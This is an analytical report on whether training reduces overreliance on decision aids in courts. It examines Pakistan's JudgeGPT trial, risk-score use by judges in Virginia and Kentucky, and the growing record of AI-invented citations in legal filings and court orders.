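The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, a program searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes for matching keywords, then adds the ten best passages to the question before the model answers. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has received. Footnotes in its answers open the passages, so a judge can check an answer against its source in seconds.

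This makes checking much easier than with an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't rule out errors. A keyword search can miss the most important precedent, and the model can misread a passage or fill a gap from its training data. The footnotes may also make judges less careful. In the study of 46 physicians, participants resisted far fewer wrong answers when the advice came with a citation.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
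|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024 (487), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| Generic training only | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures by video over three weeks, plus assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly practised checking citations and other output against the source. The lecturer also warned them about bias, invented citations, and general questions not tied to a particular law or precedent, which language models are especially likely to answer with made-up information.

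The generic course also had six lectures, assignments and a final project. It covered legal research tools, machine learning, and the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. The trial therefore compares training on one tool with more general lessons that included some AI literacy. Every group received teaching, so the trial could not have shown what happens to judges who learn nothing about AI, even with a perfect measure of overreliance.

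### How much judges used the chatbot

Judges who took the targeted course logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, which had no access. Judges with access and the generic course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts than the control group.

These totals exaggerate the difference, because most of the judges with targeted training got their accounts 5 or 11 months before the others. After 40 weeks of access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts on average, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges with generic training. Some of this use was homework, since the targeted course's assignments required AI. But the gap kept widening long after the three weeks of lectures, so homework can't be the whole explanation.

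Use of JudgeGPT later fell. In March 2025, 692 people sent it 26,495 prompts. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 account holders sent it 3,232 prompts. Judges may have lost interest or moved to newer chatbots. If they moved, the value of the course depends on whether they also check the sources of a chatbot that doesn't supply passages from Pakistani law. The researchers did not test whether they do.

The control group probably used AI too. In the follow-up survey, about 55% of its judges said they used generative AI at least once a week. Targeted training raised weekly use by about 13 percentage points. Generic training with access raised it by about 5 points, but neither this increase nor the difference between the two courses was statistically significant.

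Support for using AI assistants in judicial work also rose by about 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 4 in both groups with access, so the targeted course added nothing to the effect of having the tool. Judges with targeted training were slightly more likely than the control group to believe that a course on AI could make them more productive. Greater enthusiasm for AI could, however, make judges check its output less. Judges with generic training were less likely to answer the survey (53% of those with access and 58% of those without, compared with 73% of those with targeted training), but the results for targeted training remained positive when Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for this.

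### What judges asked it to do

The platform stored every conversation, and the researchers used a language model to sort the judges' prompts. On average, judges used about 40% of their conversations for general legal questions, 17% for improving text they had written, 15% for generating new text and 12% for finding legal sources. About 4% were for summarising a document or answering questions about it.

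Compared with generic training, targeted training shifted judges' use of AI towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions. This is the trial's best evidence that the course made judges' use of AI safer. Judges can check a grammar edit by comparing it with their draft, but they have to look up the law to check an answer about whether a plaintiff must appear in person. The judges seem to have learned which tasks carry more risk, which is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

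The researchers also classified how much judicial work judges handed over to JudgeGPT. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted JudgeGPT only to write, edit or format it. In another fifth, judges delegated substantive work, asking it to decide a case, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. For example, one judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end.

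The effect of training on this delegated fifth matters most for overreliance. Appendix figure A7 covers it, but in describing the figure Mehmood and colleagues report only that trained judges more often made the decision themselves and asked the AI to implement it. They don't say that delegation fell. The increase in tasks that judges had already decided could have come entirely from the drop in open legal questions, with delegation unchanged. The figure's note also names the control group as the comparison, which must be a mistake, because judges without access had no conversations to classify.

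Even a large drop in the delegated share might not have reduced the number of delegated decisions. If judges with generic training sent 50 prompts in 40 weeks and delegated a fifth of them, they would have delegated 10. Judges with targeted training sent at least 200 prompts, so they would have had to delegate no more than 5% to match that number.

### Does more use lead to more accepted errors?

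The same arithmetic applies to wrong answers. The number that a judge accepts is

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{questions asked} \times \text{share answered wrongly} \times \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

The last factor is overreliance. A good course should reduce it by teaching judges to check, and should reduce the second factor by steering them towards tasks that AI does well. But the targeted course at least quadrupled the first factor. If judges with targeted training are to accept no more wrong answers than judges with generic training, the product of the other two factors has to fall by at least three-quarters. The lesson on automation bias that Skitka and colleagues gave to students in their simulator cut the acceptance rate for wrong advice by only about a third.

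In the following example, only the numbers of prompts are based on the trial. The other figures are imaginary and assume that the targeted course works well.

| Per judge over 40 weeks | Generic training | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 | 200 |
| Share that are open legal questions | 50% | 35% |
| Open legal questions | 25 | 70 |
| Wrong answers, if 20% are wrong | 5 | 14 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 60% | 40% |
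| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 5.6 |

The targeted course makes judges ask a smaller share of risky questions and accept a smaller share of wrong answers. They still accept nearly twice as many wrong answers in total, but the course isn't a failure, because they also get 56 right answers instead of 20. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and on what judges would have done otherwise. A judge who relied on memory, or asked a chatbot with no access to Pakistani case law, might have made more mistakes than with JudgeGPT.

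Mehmood and colleagues give no error rate for JudgeGPT's answers, and the language model that sorted the conversations was given only the judges' prompts. They also don't report how often judges opened the footnotes, which would have shown whether the practice in checking sources became a habit. The trial covers self-reports and results at work, but not how judges handled planted errors.

### Resolved cases

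Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts where many judges had taken the first targeted course, in March 2024, with districts where few had. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken it. The researchers estimate that training this share of judges raised the number of cases resolved in 2024 by 1,848, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

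Overreliance could speed up the courts, because a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it closely will finish sooner than one who checks every citation. A rise in resolved cases is therefore not evidence that judges are relying on AI appropriately.

The case data also can't separate the effect of training from that of access, because every judge in the first course received both. Mehmood and colleagues attribute this to overlapping rollouts of targeted and generic training, which meant that districts with many judges in one group tended to have many in the other. A simpler reason is that, according to their timetable, the group with generic training and access received its accounts in February 2025, after the case data ended in December 2024. Another 492 judges took the targeted course in September and October 2024 but don't count as trained in this analysis, which makes the comparison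 even less clear.

The 6.3% may not be an effect of the programme. The researchers randomly chose which volunteers took the first course, but a district's share of trained judges also depends on how many of its judges volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may have had more energetic leadership or been part of other reforms. The researchers found no significant differences between districts with higher and lower shares before the trial. This is reassuring, but the districts could still have changed differently in 2024, an unusual year in which courts across the country resolved 50% more cases than in 2023.

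The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. In their cost-benefit calculation, Mehmood and colleagues convert it to 38.5 extra resolved cases a month for each judge with JudgeGPT, an increase of about a third. From March to August 2024, when almost all account holders were judges from the first course, account holders averaged about 10 conversations a month each. For the estimate to be right, every conversation, including requests to correct grammar, would have had to lead to nearly four extra resolved cases. The course may have helped judges in other ways, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

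The summary statistics are also puzzling. The share of a district's judges who had taken the first course has an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share can't exceed 1. If the researchers used these values in the analysis, a few extreme districts could have produced the result. The estimate did stay positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

### Appeals

If judges were accepting bad answers from JudgeGPT, more losing parties might appeal. Mehmood and colleagues found fewer appeals in districts with more trained judges. At the median share of trained judges, the estimated drop is about 0.17 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which is less than 1% of the average of 19.4.

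This drop in appeals may well be due to chance. Its p-value is .082 before correcting for the number of outcomes tested. After correction, it is significant under a method that tolerates a certain share of false findings (q = .043), but clearly not under a stricter one (Westfall–Young, p = .464). It is safer to conclude that appeals did not noticeably change.

Appeals are also a poor way to detect AI errors that judges accepted. Someone has to notice the mistake, think it worth challenging and be able to pay for an appeal. If JudgeGPT gives a judge a plausible but outdated rule and neither lawyer notices, the error won't prompt an appeal. Many appeals against decisions from late 2024 would also be missing from that year's figures.

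Reversals would be more informative, because they show that a higher court found the decision wrong. Mehmood and colleagues say it may take several years before they can meaningfully observe reversals. If the figures are available only by district, they will still be hard to interpret, because each district's figure will include reversals of decisions by judges with and without JudgeGPT.

### The quality of written opinions

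The researchers also compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the courses. GPT-5-mini, a language model, chose the better opinion in each pair based on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later opinion in 42% of comparisons for the control group and an estimated 59% for judges with targeted training and access.

To validate this measure, two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second lawyer, though this is not a very strict standard, since the lawyers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the pairs.

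The difference of 17 percentage points is only weak evidence of an improvement. The estimate is based on 259 judges, and the method behind it is unreliable here because a judge's group only weakly predicted whether the judge used JudgeGPT. The Anderson–Rubin test, which is designed for this problem, showed no significant effect on quality for the two groups with access taken together (p = .194). The estimated gain for judges with generic training and access was larger, at 40 points, but so uncertain that it is compatible with no gain or a loss.

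The result therefore doesn't show that targeted training protects the quality of opinions. Mehmood and colleagues nevertheless warn in their ethics appendix that access to AI alone may reduce quality compared with no access, and they call targeted training essential for maintaining quality. Their table of results shows no such reduction.

A preference for the better-written opinion would also not reveal whether the judge had accepted false information. Neither the model nor the lawyers were asked to check whether cited cases existed or supported the point. The researchers separately counted references to statutes and precedents as a measure of legal argument, so an invented precedent would have increased the count. Opinions from judges with access contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, which suggests that these judges copied some AI output.

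### The registered plan and the published results

The trial's registry entry, Ash and Mehmood's *Courts of Tomorrow* (May 2024), listed the main outcomes as participation, use of the tool, the quality of judgments, and judges' views of AI and its effect on their productivity. Resolved cases were a secondary outcome, to be added if the data became available. Reporting them is therefore reasonable, but Mehmood and colleagues give them more prominence in the paper than the plan did.

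The plan contained no measure of overreliance, although it described the system, "especially with the associated training", as protected against hallucination and false citations. One planned analysis could have come close to testing that claim. Ash and Mehmood intended to match each judge's rulings to the chatbot's answers to that judge, to see when and how judges used them. If lawyers had marked the wrong answers, the matching would have shown which of those ended up in rulings. The 2026 paper does not include this analysis.

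The source of the opinions also changed. The Federal Judicial Academy was to obtain a random sample of 50 judgments before and after its training programmes. In the published trial, judges instead submitted opinions through the courses, because Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise lower-court judgments. Judges could presumably choose which opinions to submit, and those who had just completed a course on AI drafting may have chosen differently from the control group.

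The design also changed from the original plan, which had two groups, one taking the course early in 2024 and the other later that year. After interest grew, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), a design document from October, added the generic course. It shows that only the 580 judges who registered later could be assigned to any of the three groups. The first 979 judges all received targeted training and were randomly assigned only to take it in March or September 2024.

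The main comparison between targeted and generic training therefore mixes early volunteers with later ones, and the two groups differed before the trial. For example, the early volunteers in the first course rated their legal research skills at 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for the later judges who got targeted training. People who sign up first for an AI course are also probably keener to use AI.

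The comparison between the 218 later judges with targeted training and the 180 with generic training and access avoids this problem, and is much less favourable to the targeted course. The share of frequent AI users was 8 points higher than in the control group after targeted training and 7 points higher after generic training, and neither increase was significant. The increase was 21 points for the early volunteers from March 2024. The weaker result may be partly because 71 of the 218 judges never received an account, as they had not completed a compulsory survey. Mehmood and colleagues don't report logins and prompts separately for the 218, so it is unclear how much of the large gap in use would remain in this comparison.

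The October document also included a plan to show an anti-hallucination warning in the chatbot to judges with generic training and access. The 2026 paper doesn't mention this warning when describing what that group received. It reports only that judges with JudgeGPT learned about the nature of language models and the need to verify their output, and that the generic course included information on reducing risks.

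If the warning did appear, the trial compared the full targeted course with a generic course plus a warning. The warning could then explain part of the gap in use by putting judges off the chatbot. It might also have discouraged legal questions, yet these made up a larger share of prompts in this group than among judges with targeted training. If the researchers dropped the warning, they lost a chance to learn whether judges respond to one differently from the lay people who read Wisconsin's cautions. To test the warning properly, they would have needed another group with the generic course and access but no warning.

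### How researchers could still measure accepted errors

As a cheap first study, Pakistani lawyers could mark a random sample of JudgeGPT's stored answers to legal questions as right or wrong, without knowing which course the judge had taken. This would show whether trained judges' questions get fewer wrong answers. Where a judge had also submitted an opinion on the same case, the lawyers could check whether the opinion repeated a wrong answer. There may be few such cases, however, because judges submitted only some of their opinions.

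An experiment with planted errors would answer the question more directly. Judges would work on invented case files, so no real litigant would be at risk, and some of the advice would cite a case that doesn't support the conclusion. The researchers would also record whether each judge opened the source. They have already randomly assigned the 398 later judges to targeted training or to generic training with access, and these two groups would suit the experiment.

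Those judges would be enough to reliably detect a difference in overreliance of roughly 10 percentage points, if most of them took part and their scores varied as much as those of the Estonian pupils, who also saw four wrong answers each. The test would now come more than a year after the courses, so if it found no difference, researchers could not tell whether the targeted course had never reduced overreliance or whether its effect had faded.

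## How far the findings carry over to working judges and lawyers

Judges and lawyers use risk scores to predict what a defendant will do, and chatbots and legal research tools to find and write text. According to court records, judges often set risk scores aside, but lawyers, law clerks and a few judges have unknowingly put material invented by AI into filings and orders. Training that reduces one of these problems could make the other worse.

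### Risk scores in Virginia

In 1994, Virginia's lawmakers abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, they set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and the state's sentencing commission developed a risk score to choose them. Since July 2002, courts throughout the state have used the score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is low enough, the probation officer or prosecutor who fills in the worksheets ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. The alternative might be probation, treatment or a shorter stay in a local jail, and the judge is free to refuse the recommendation.

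Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the scores influenced sentences by comparing offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly alike except that only one group was recommended for diversion. That group was 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and its sentences were about 23% shorter, so judges did pay attention to the recommendation. But fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion were diverted, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Prosecutors share the responsibility for these departures, because most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that prosecution and defence have agreed.

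Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, counted the sentences for the fiscal year 2016:

| | Low risk (diversion recommended) | Higher risk (diversion not recommended) |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 3,396 | 4,020 |
| Received an alternative sentence | 1,433 (42%) | 941 (23%) |
| Did not | 1,963 (58%) | 3,079 (77%) |

Individual judges diverted from 7% to 85% of their low-risk offenders. Some of this spread reflects differences between districts. Some is chance, since Virginia's 161 circuit judges handled an average of only about 21 such offenders each. Garrett and Monahan take no position on how consistent judges should be.

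Judges turned down 58% of the recommendations to divert, but a rejection counts as underreliance only if the advice was right. When the commission rechecked the score in 2012, 12% of low-risk drug offenders and 19% of low-risk larceny and fraud offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44% and 38% of higher-risk offenders. If the low-risk rates still held in 2016 and judges were no better than chance at spotting the exceptions, they would have rejected 58% of the right predictions, about 1,600 to 1,700, and accepted 42% of the wrong ones, about 170 to 270. These rates of underreliance and overreliance are fairly close, but the counts differ widely because most of the predictions were right.

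A judge can understand and believe a risk prediction and still have good reason not to follow it. Being young raises a defendant's risk score, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but the actual rise was 4 points.

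Judges also need programmes to send people to. Of the 85 judges who answered Garrett and Monahan's survey, seven in ten rated the available programmes as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more programmes would change their sentencing. One wrote that a first interview with the local mental health service took thirteen weeks to arrange. In the sentencing data, judges in districts with more treatment places used alternative sentences more often, which is consistent with these complaints.

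Following the score more closely might not have achieved much either. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that adopting it reduced reoffending, and in the courts that responded most to it, black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants'. In the version published in 2024, they again conclude that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that the judges had other objectives. Underreliance therefore looks like the more common fault in the Virginia records, but the records don't establish how many of the rejections were mistakes.

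### Bail decisions in Kentucky

For some time, Kentucky's judges had predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial, but no advice on what to do about them. According to the economist Albright, a June 2011 policy added the advice to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Garrett and Monahan recount that in 2013 the state's Supreme Court ordered judges to speed up the release of such defendants and to give written reasons if they set cash bail. Many judges did not follow the recommendations, and some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger" as their reason. In 2017, the court issued another rule to make practice uniform.

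Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges changed how they set bail after the 2011 reform, then drifted back towards their old habits. The same seems to have happened in Virginia. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from recommendations to release defendants as much as 66% of the time.

These departures matter because jurisdictions often adopt risk scores with the stated goal of reducing the number of people in jail and prison, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, also write that the way jurisdictions have introduced pretrial tools has limited their benefits. But in bail decisions, as in sentencing, the record doesn't show why a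 judge departed from the score. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may disbelieve the score or may fear a case that goes wrong.

### What Virginia's judges learned about the score

Garrett and Monahan asked the sentencing commission for the training that judges received on the score. The training consisted of two slides in a 26-slide presentation for newly appointed judges. The slides briefly explained the tool and stated that alternative sanctions are possible for eligible offenders and that compliance is discretionary. At the time of the study, judges received no further training on the score.

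So Virginia's figures describe judges with almost no training and can't show what a proper course would do, but they do suggest what it should cover. The score ranks offenders without stating how likely each one is to reoffend, and judges have to flip through the worksheets to find it. Judges who hadn't read the commission's reports might never have learned that 12% of low-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction, compared with 44% of the others. A course could teach judges this, along with which facts the score already counts, so that they don't count them twice. The students in the ship simulator followed more good advice after a similar explanation, although that comparison was weak.

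A lesson on automation bias, which warns against trusting a score too much, would push these judges in the wrong direction. About a third of those surveyed relied mainly on their own experience in judging risk. One paid very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Garrett and Monahan also cite a non-representative survey of 137 judges in 37 states, many of whom thought their own judgment was more accurate than the tools.

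Better training alone would probably not be enough. Garrett and Monahan summarise a survey on juvenile courts in four states, in which half of the judges and probation officers often overrode the recommendations of assessment tools. The survey's researchers blamed a lack of training, but also inadequate resources and unsuitable tools. A judge who has learned to trust the score still has nowhere to send a low-risk offender if the county has no drug treatment.

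### Invented citations in filings and orders

Chatbots and research tools create the opposite problem. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a case that doesn't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, with around 90% of the decisions written that year. By early May 2026, the total had reached 1,398. Vaquill (2026), a vendor of legal software, puts it at 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The list tripled in less than ten months, growing by about five decisions a day both before and after May.

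In 25 of the 43 decisions listed for 23 April to 6 May 2026, the person who had used AI was representing themselves in court, and no professional course would have reached them. Lawyers were responsible in 15. Of the other three entries, one does not give the type of user and two concern orders or rulings by judges.

Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as users of AI in a criminal case that reached the Supreme Court of Georgia, and records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. The justices vacated the judge's order, suspended the prosecutor from appearing before them for six months and required 12 hours of legal education. In India, a lawyer alleged that nearly all the Supreme Court judgments cited by a company-law tribunal in Mumbai could not be verified. The Supreme Court had asked for a list of the disputed citations but had not yet decided whether they were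 false. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist.

The best documented cases involving judges come from two US federal courts. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey admitted in October 2025 that members of their staff had used AI to help prepare court orders. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the errors included misquoted state law, fake quotes attributed to defendants and references to people unconnected to the case. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges withdrew the decisions after litigants pointed out the mistakes.

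A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information, and a law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research. FedScoop reports that Neals told the Senate the intern had acted without authorization and against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. Neals was defending his chambers, but if his account is right, the intern did not need to be taught whether ChatGPT was allowed. The chambers policy had only been verbal, and Neals has since put it in writing.

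A rule against using a tool doesn't teach people how to check its output, though. An intern can know that a judge forbids ChatGPT without knowing that it makes up cases, or may assume the judge is only worried about confidentiality. The public accounts don't cover what the intern or Wingate's clerk knew about invented citations. Both judges said the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review. A second reader who looked up the quotations would have caught the errors whatever the drafter had learned.

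Bans are also becoming harder to apply. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) notes in its letter to the Senate that legal research tools now have AI functions built in. Three of the 15 lawyers' cases in Charlotin's two weeks of data involved such products, two from LexisNexis and one called CoCounsel. A lawyer who had learned to avoid ChatGPT for case law might still trust these tools too much.

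### Why the cases can't give a rate

To calculate overreliance from Charlotin's list, researchers would need to know how many invented citations AI tools gave lawyers and how many the lawyers accepted. The list includes only some of the accepted citations and doesn't record how many the tools gave, since citations that lawyers recognize as invented and delete never appear in court records. The list would look the same whether lawyers had filed 2,000 of 4,000 invented citations, an overreliance rate of 50%, or 2,000 of 200,000, a rate of 1%.

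Even the number of accepted inventions is incomplete, because a decision is listed only if someone noticed the invention, a court addressed it in more than a passing reference, and Charlotin found the decision. He writes that he does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in filings. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for research on the internet and the law, used the list to study which US lawyers submit such filings. According to the analysis, its sample wasn't comprehensive and became outdated almost immediately.

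Changes in the list over time are also hard to interpret. It could grow because lawyers check less, more of them use AI, judges have learned to look for fakes, or Charlotin has become better known and more people send him cases. If a state bar trained all its members, cases might rise the next year because the course led lawyers to use AI more, as the targeted course on JudgeGPT did with judges, or because it made them better at spotting their opponents' mistakes.

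The list can show which errors get through. In 18 of the 43 decisions from those two weeks, someone had invented a quotation from a source or misrepresented what it held. Charlotin records no invented source in five of those 18, so checking only that every cited case exists would have caught nothing in them.

### Lessons as a penalty, and rules to verify

In 4 of the 43 decisions, judges ordered lawyers who had submitted invented citations to take continuing legal education, the courses that lawyers take to keep their licence. One lawyer in California had to attend four hours of live classes and pay a fine of $1,001. These orders can't show whether the courses work, because a lawyer who has paid a fine and had to tell clients or other courts about it will probably check citations for years even without a course.

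Bar associations that require every member to take a course on AI could test, at little cost, whether it reduces overreliance among working lawyers. They could randomly assign members to take the course in spring or autumn, then ask both groups in summer to review a draft brief containing sound citations, invented ones and real cases that don't support the point. Lawyers who flagged the sound citations too would be showing general distrust rather than an ability to spot the bad ones.

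Florida's courts have instead adopted a rule that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The rule covers both kinds of error in Charlotin's list. Skitka and colleagues gave some of their students a similar order to verify, which made no reliable difference, but the students, unlike a lawyer who signs a false statement to a court, faced no penalty. People who had to answer for their accuracy in flight simulations relied on automation less. Lawyers may still come to sign the statement out of habit, without checking.

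### Judging often has no answer key

A course can teach people to tell right advice from wrong only if someone knows which advice is right. With risk scores, nobody knows this for an individual case. If a score puts a defendant in a group in which 44% are reconvicted and he is not, the score wasn't wrong, because 56% of that group are not reconvicted. Reoffending is also hard to predict with any tool. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

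Practising on a tool's errors would probably help much less with risk scores than with photos of traffic lights, because there may be no recognisable kind of defendant for whom the score fails. Lay people who learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended didn't change how they used the program's predictions. Teaching judges the reconviction rates for each risk group is more promising, because they wouldn't have to guess which defendants are exceptions.

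Researchers can still identify one kind of error by altering the scores themselves, as in the anchoring experiment with COMPAS. The same method could test whether judicial education reduces anchoring. One group of judges would take a course on anchoring, another would take an unrelated course, and both would then sentence the same fictional defendants with altered scores. A smaller gap between the sentences for raised and lowered scores in the first group would suggest that the course had helped, but the gap would also shrink if those judges ignored all scores. The researchers would therefore also need to check whether trained judges still distinguished between defendants whose unaltered scores were far apart.

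Lawyers can check definitively whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation appears in it. Their training also usually lets them see whether the case supports the argument, whereas many of the Estonian pupils probably couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. Lessons on invented citations should therefore work at least as well with lawyers as the short lessons did with pupils, and probably better.

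The quality of legal reasoning lies somewhere in between. The two Pakistani lawyers who compared opinions for the JudgeGPT trial often disagreed about which was better. If experts can't agree on which argument is sound, a course can't reliably correct a judge for accepting a weak one from a chatbot.

### Feedback comes late or not at all

Virginia's commission counts felony convictions up to three years after release, and by then the judge has sentenced hundreds of other people. Judges will probably hear about a low-risk offender who reoffends but may never hear about one who doesn't. And if a judge keeps someone in prison, nobody can find out what they would have done outside.

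The effects of training probably fade sooner when judges get no feedback after a course, because they have little to reinforce what they learned. In one of the simulator experiments, the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared within a three-hour test. The fading influence of scores in Virginia and Kentucky is consistent with this, although judges there may have concluded from experience that the scores weren't useful.

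Courts could supply some of the missing feedback. Virginia's commission already keeps a database of all felony sentences, so it could send each judge a yearly summary of the share of offenders they diverted who were reconvicted, alongside the statewide rate. Judges would see results for groups, the level at which the scores make sense. But with about 21 low-risk offenders a year per judge, one reconviction would change a judge's rate by around 5 percentage points or more, so figures covering several years would be more reliable.

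Lawyers get quick but one-sided feedback on citations that an AI tool invents. They hear about the fakes that the other side notices but not about those that nobody checks, so the tool looks more reliable than it is.

### The errors are not always rare

Decision aids used at work usually make far fewer errors than those in laboratory experiments, but legal research tools are an exception, at least for now. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which tools that search a database of real law before answering, as JudgeGPT does, still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These rates are close to the error rates in Vicente and Matute's first experiment and in the one with radiologists reading mammograms, so the results of those experiments are less likely to mislead about lawyers than about people using a nearly perfect program. Newer versions of the tools may make fewer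 errors, and lawyers who learned to check when a quarter of the answers were wrong might then stop checking.

Errors that are rare for each citation can also be common for each document. Suppose a tool invents one citation in 100, and a brief contains 30. If the errors are independent, the chance that the brief includes at least one is 26%:

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

A single false citation can earn a lawyer a fine. Training that explains this gives lawyers a reason to check every citation, which a general warning that "AI sometimes makes mistakes" doesn't. Checking 30 citations at two minutes each takes an hour, so it is hard to justify skipping the checks to save time, even if the tool is right 99 times in 100.

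### Citations are cheap to check and reasoning is not

A lawyer with access to a case-law database can check citations easily, much as anyone could check the gauges in Skitka's simulator at a glance. Of all the evidence on short lessons, the benefit of the lesson on automation bias in that study therefore seems the most likely to carry over to such a lawyer. The benefit also seems limited, because students who had heard the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

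Checking whether an argument follows from the cases takes much longer. A judge has to read the cases and think the question through, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Here the Lahore trial with planted errors is a better guide, because the physicians also had to work through a written case to find what was wrong. It can't show what their training achieved, but it suggests that trained judges would still accept many bad arguments.

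Omission errors are the hardest to catch. If a chatbot drafts an opinion with ten genuine citations but leaves out the precedent that decides the case, checking all ten won't reveal the omission. In the simulators, experiencing missed faults in training helped against such errors. A course for judges could copy this by giving them drafts that omit a controlling case and then showing them what was missing. Judges would probably have to learn to do some research before asking the chatbot, since nothing in the draft would show that a case is missing.

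### Reasons, opponents and appeals

Judges have to answer for their decisions in ways that students and crowd workers don't. They usually give reasons, the parties look for mistakes, and a higher court may reverse the decision. Training should therefore work better in court, because people who must justify a decision have a motive to use what they learned, though the effect depends on what judges must justify.

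Wisconsin's judges must name factors other than the risk score that support the sentence, which encourages them to question the score. Kentucky's judges had to explain why they were not following the recommendation, which encourages them to accept it whether it is right or wrong. Kentucky's experience suggests that judges can meet such a requirement with a two-word explanation. Six in ten of the judges surveyed in Virginia thought that having to explain why they had not diverted a low-risk offender would lead to more diversions, and two-thirds opposed the requirement, partly because of the paperwork.

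Opposing parties are the strongest safeguard against invented citations. Litigants found the errors in both withdrawn federal opinions. They have the time to check, benefit from finding a mistake, and need no training in AI to notice that a case doesn't exist. They are less useful when the other side has no lawyer, or when both sides like the result. Judges and lawyers may also check less because they expect someone else to. In Skitka and colleagues' simulator, pairs of students followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone.

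Appeals give judges slower feedback, and on fewer decisions. The Supreme Court of Georgia vacated an order that cited invented cases, but in Virginia a defendant can't appeal on the ground that a judge failed to follow the sentencing guidelines. Appeals therefore won't teach judges there when they should have followed the risk score.

Public blame can also distort how judges use advice. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than detaining someone who would not have. Ignoring a low score is therefore often safer for such judges, however well a course has explained its accuracy. A score can also protect judges from blame. After Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, sentences for rape fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have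 protected judges who wanted to be lenient from political attack. If so, these judges followed the score for protection rather than because they found it convincing, and testing their knowledge of its accuracy would not have predicted their sentences.
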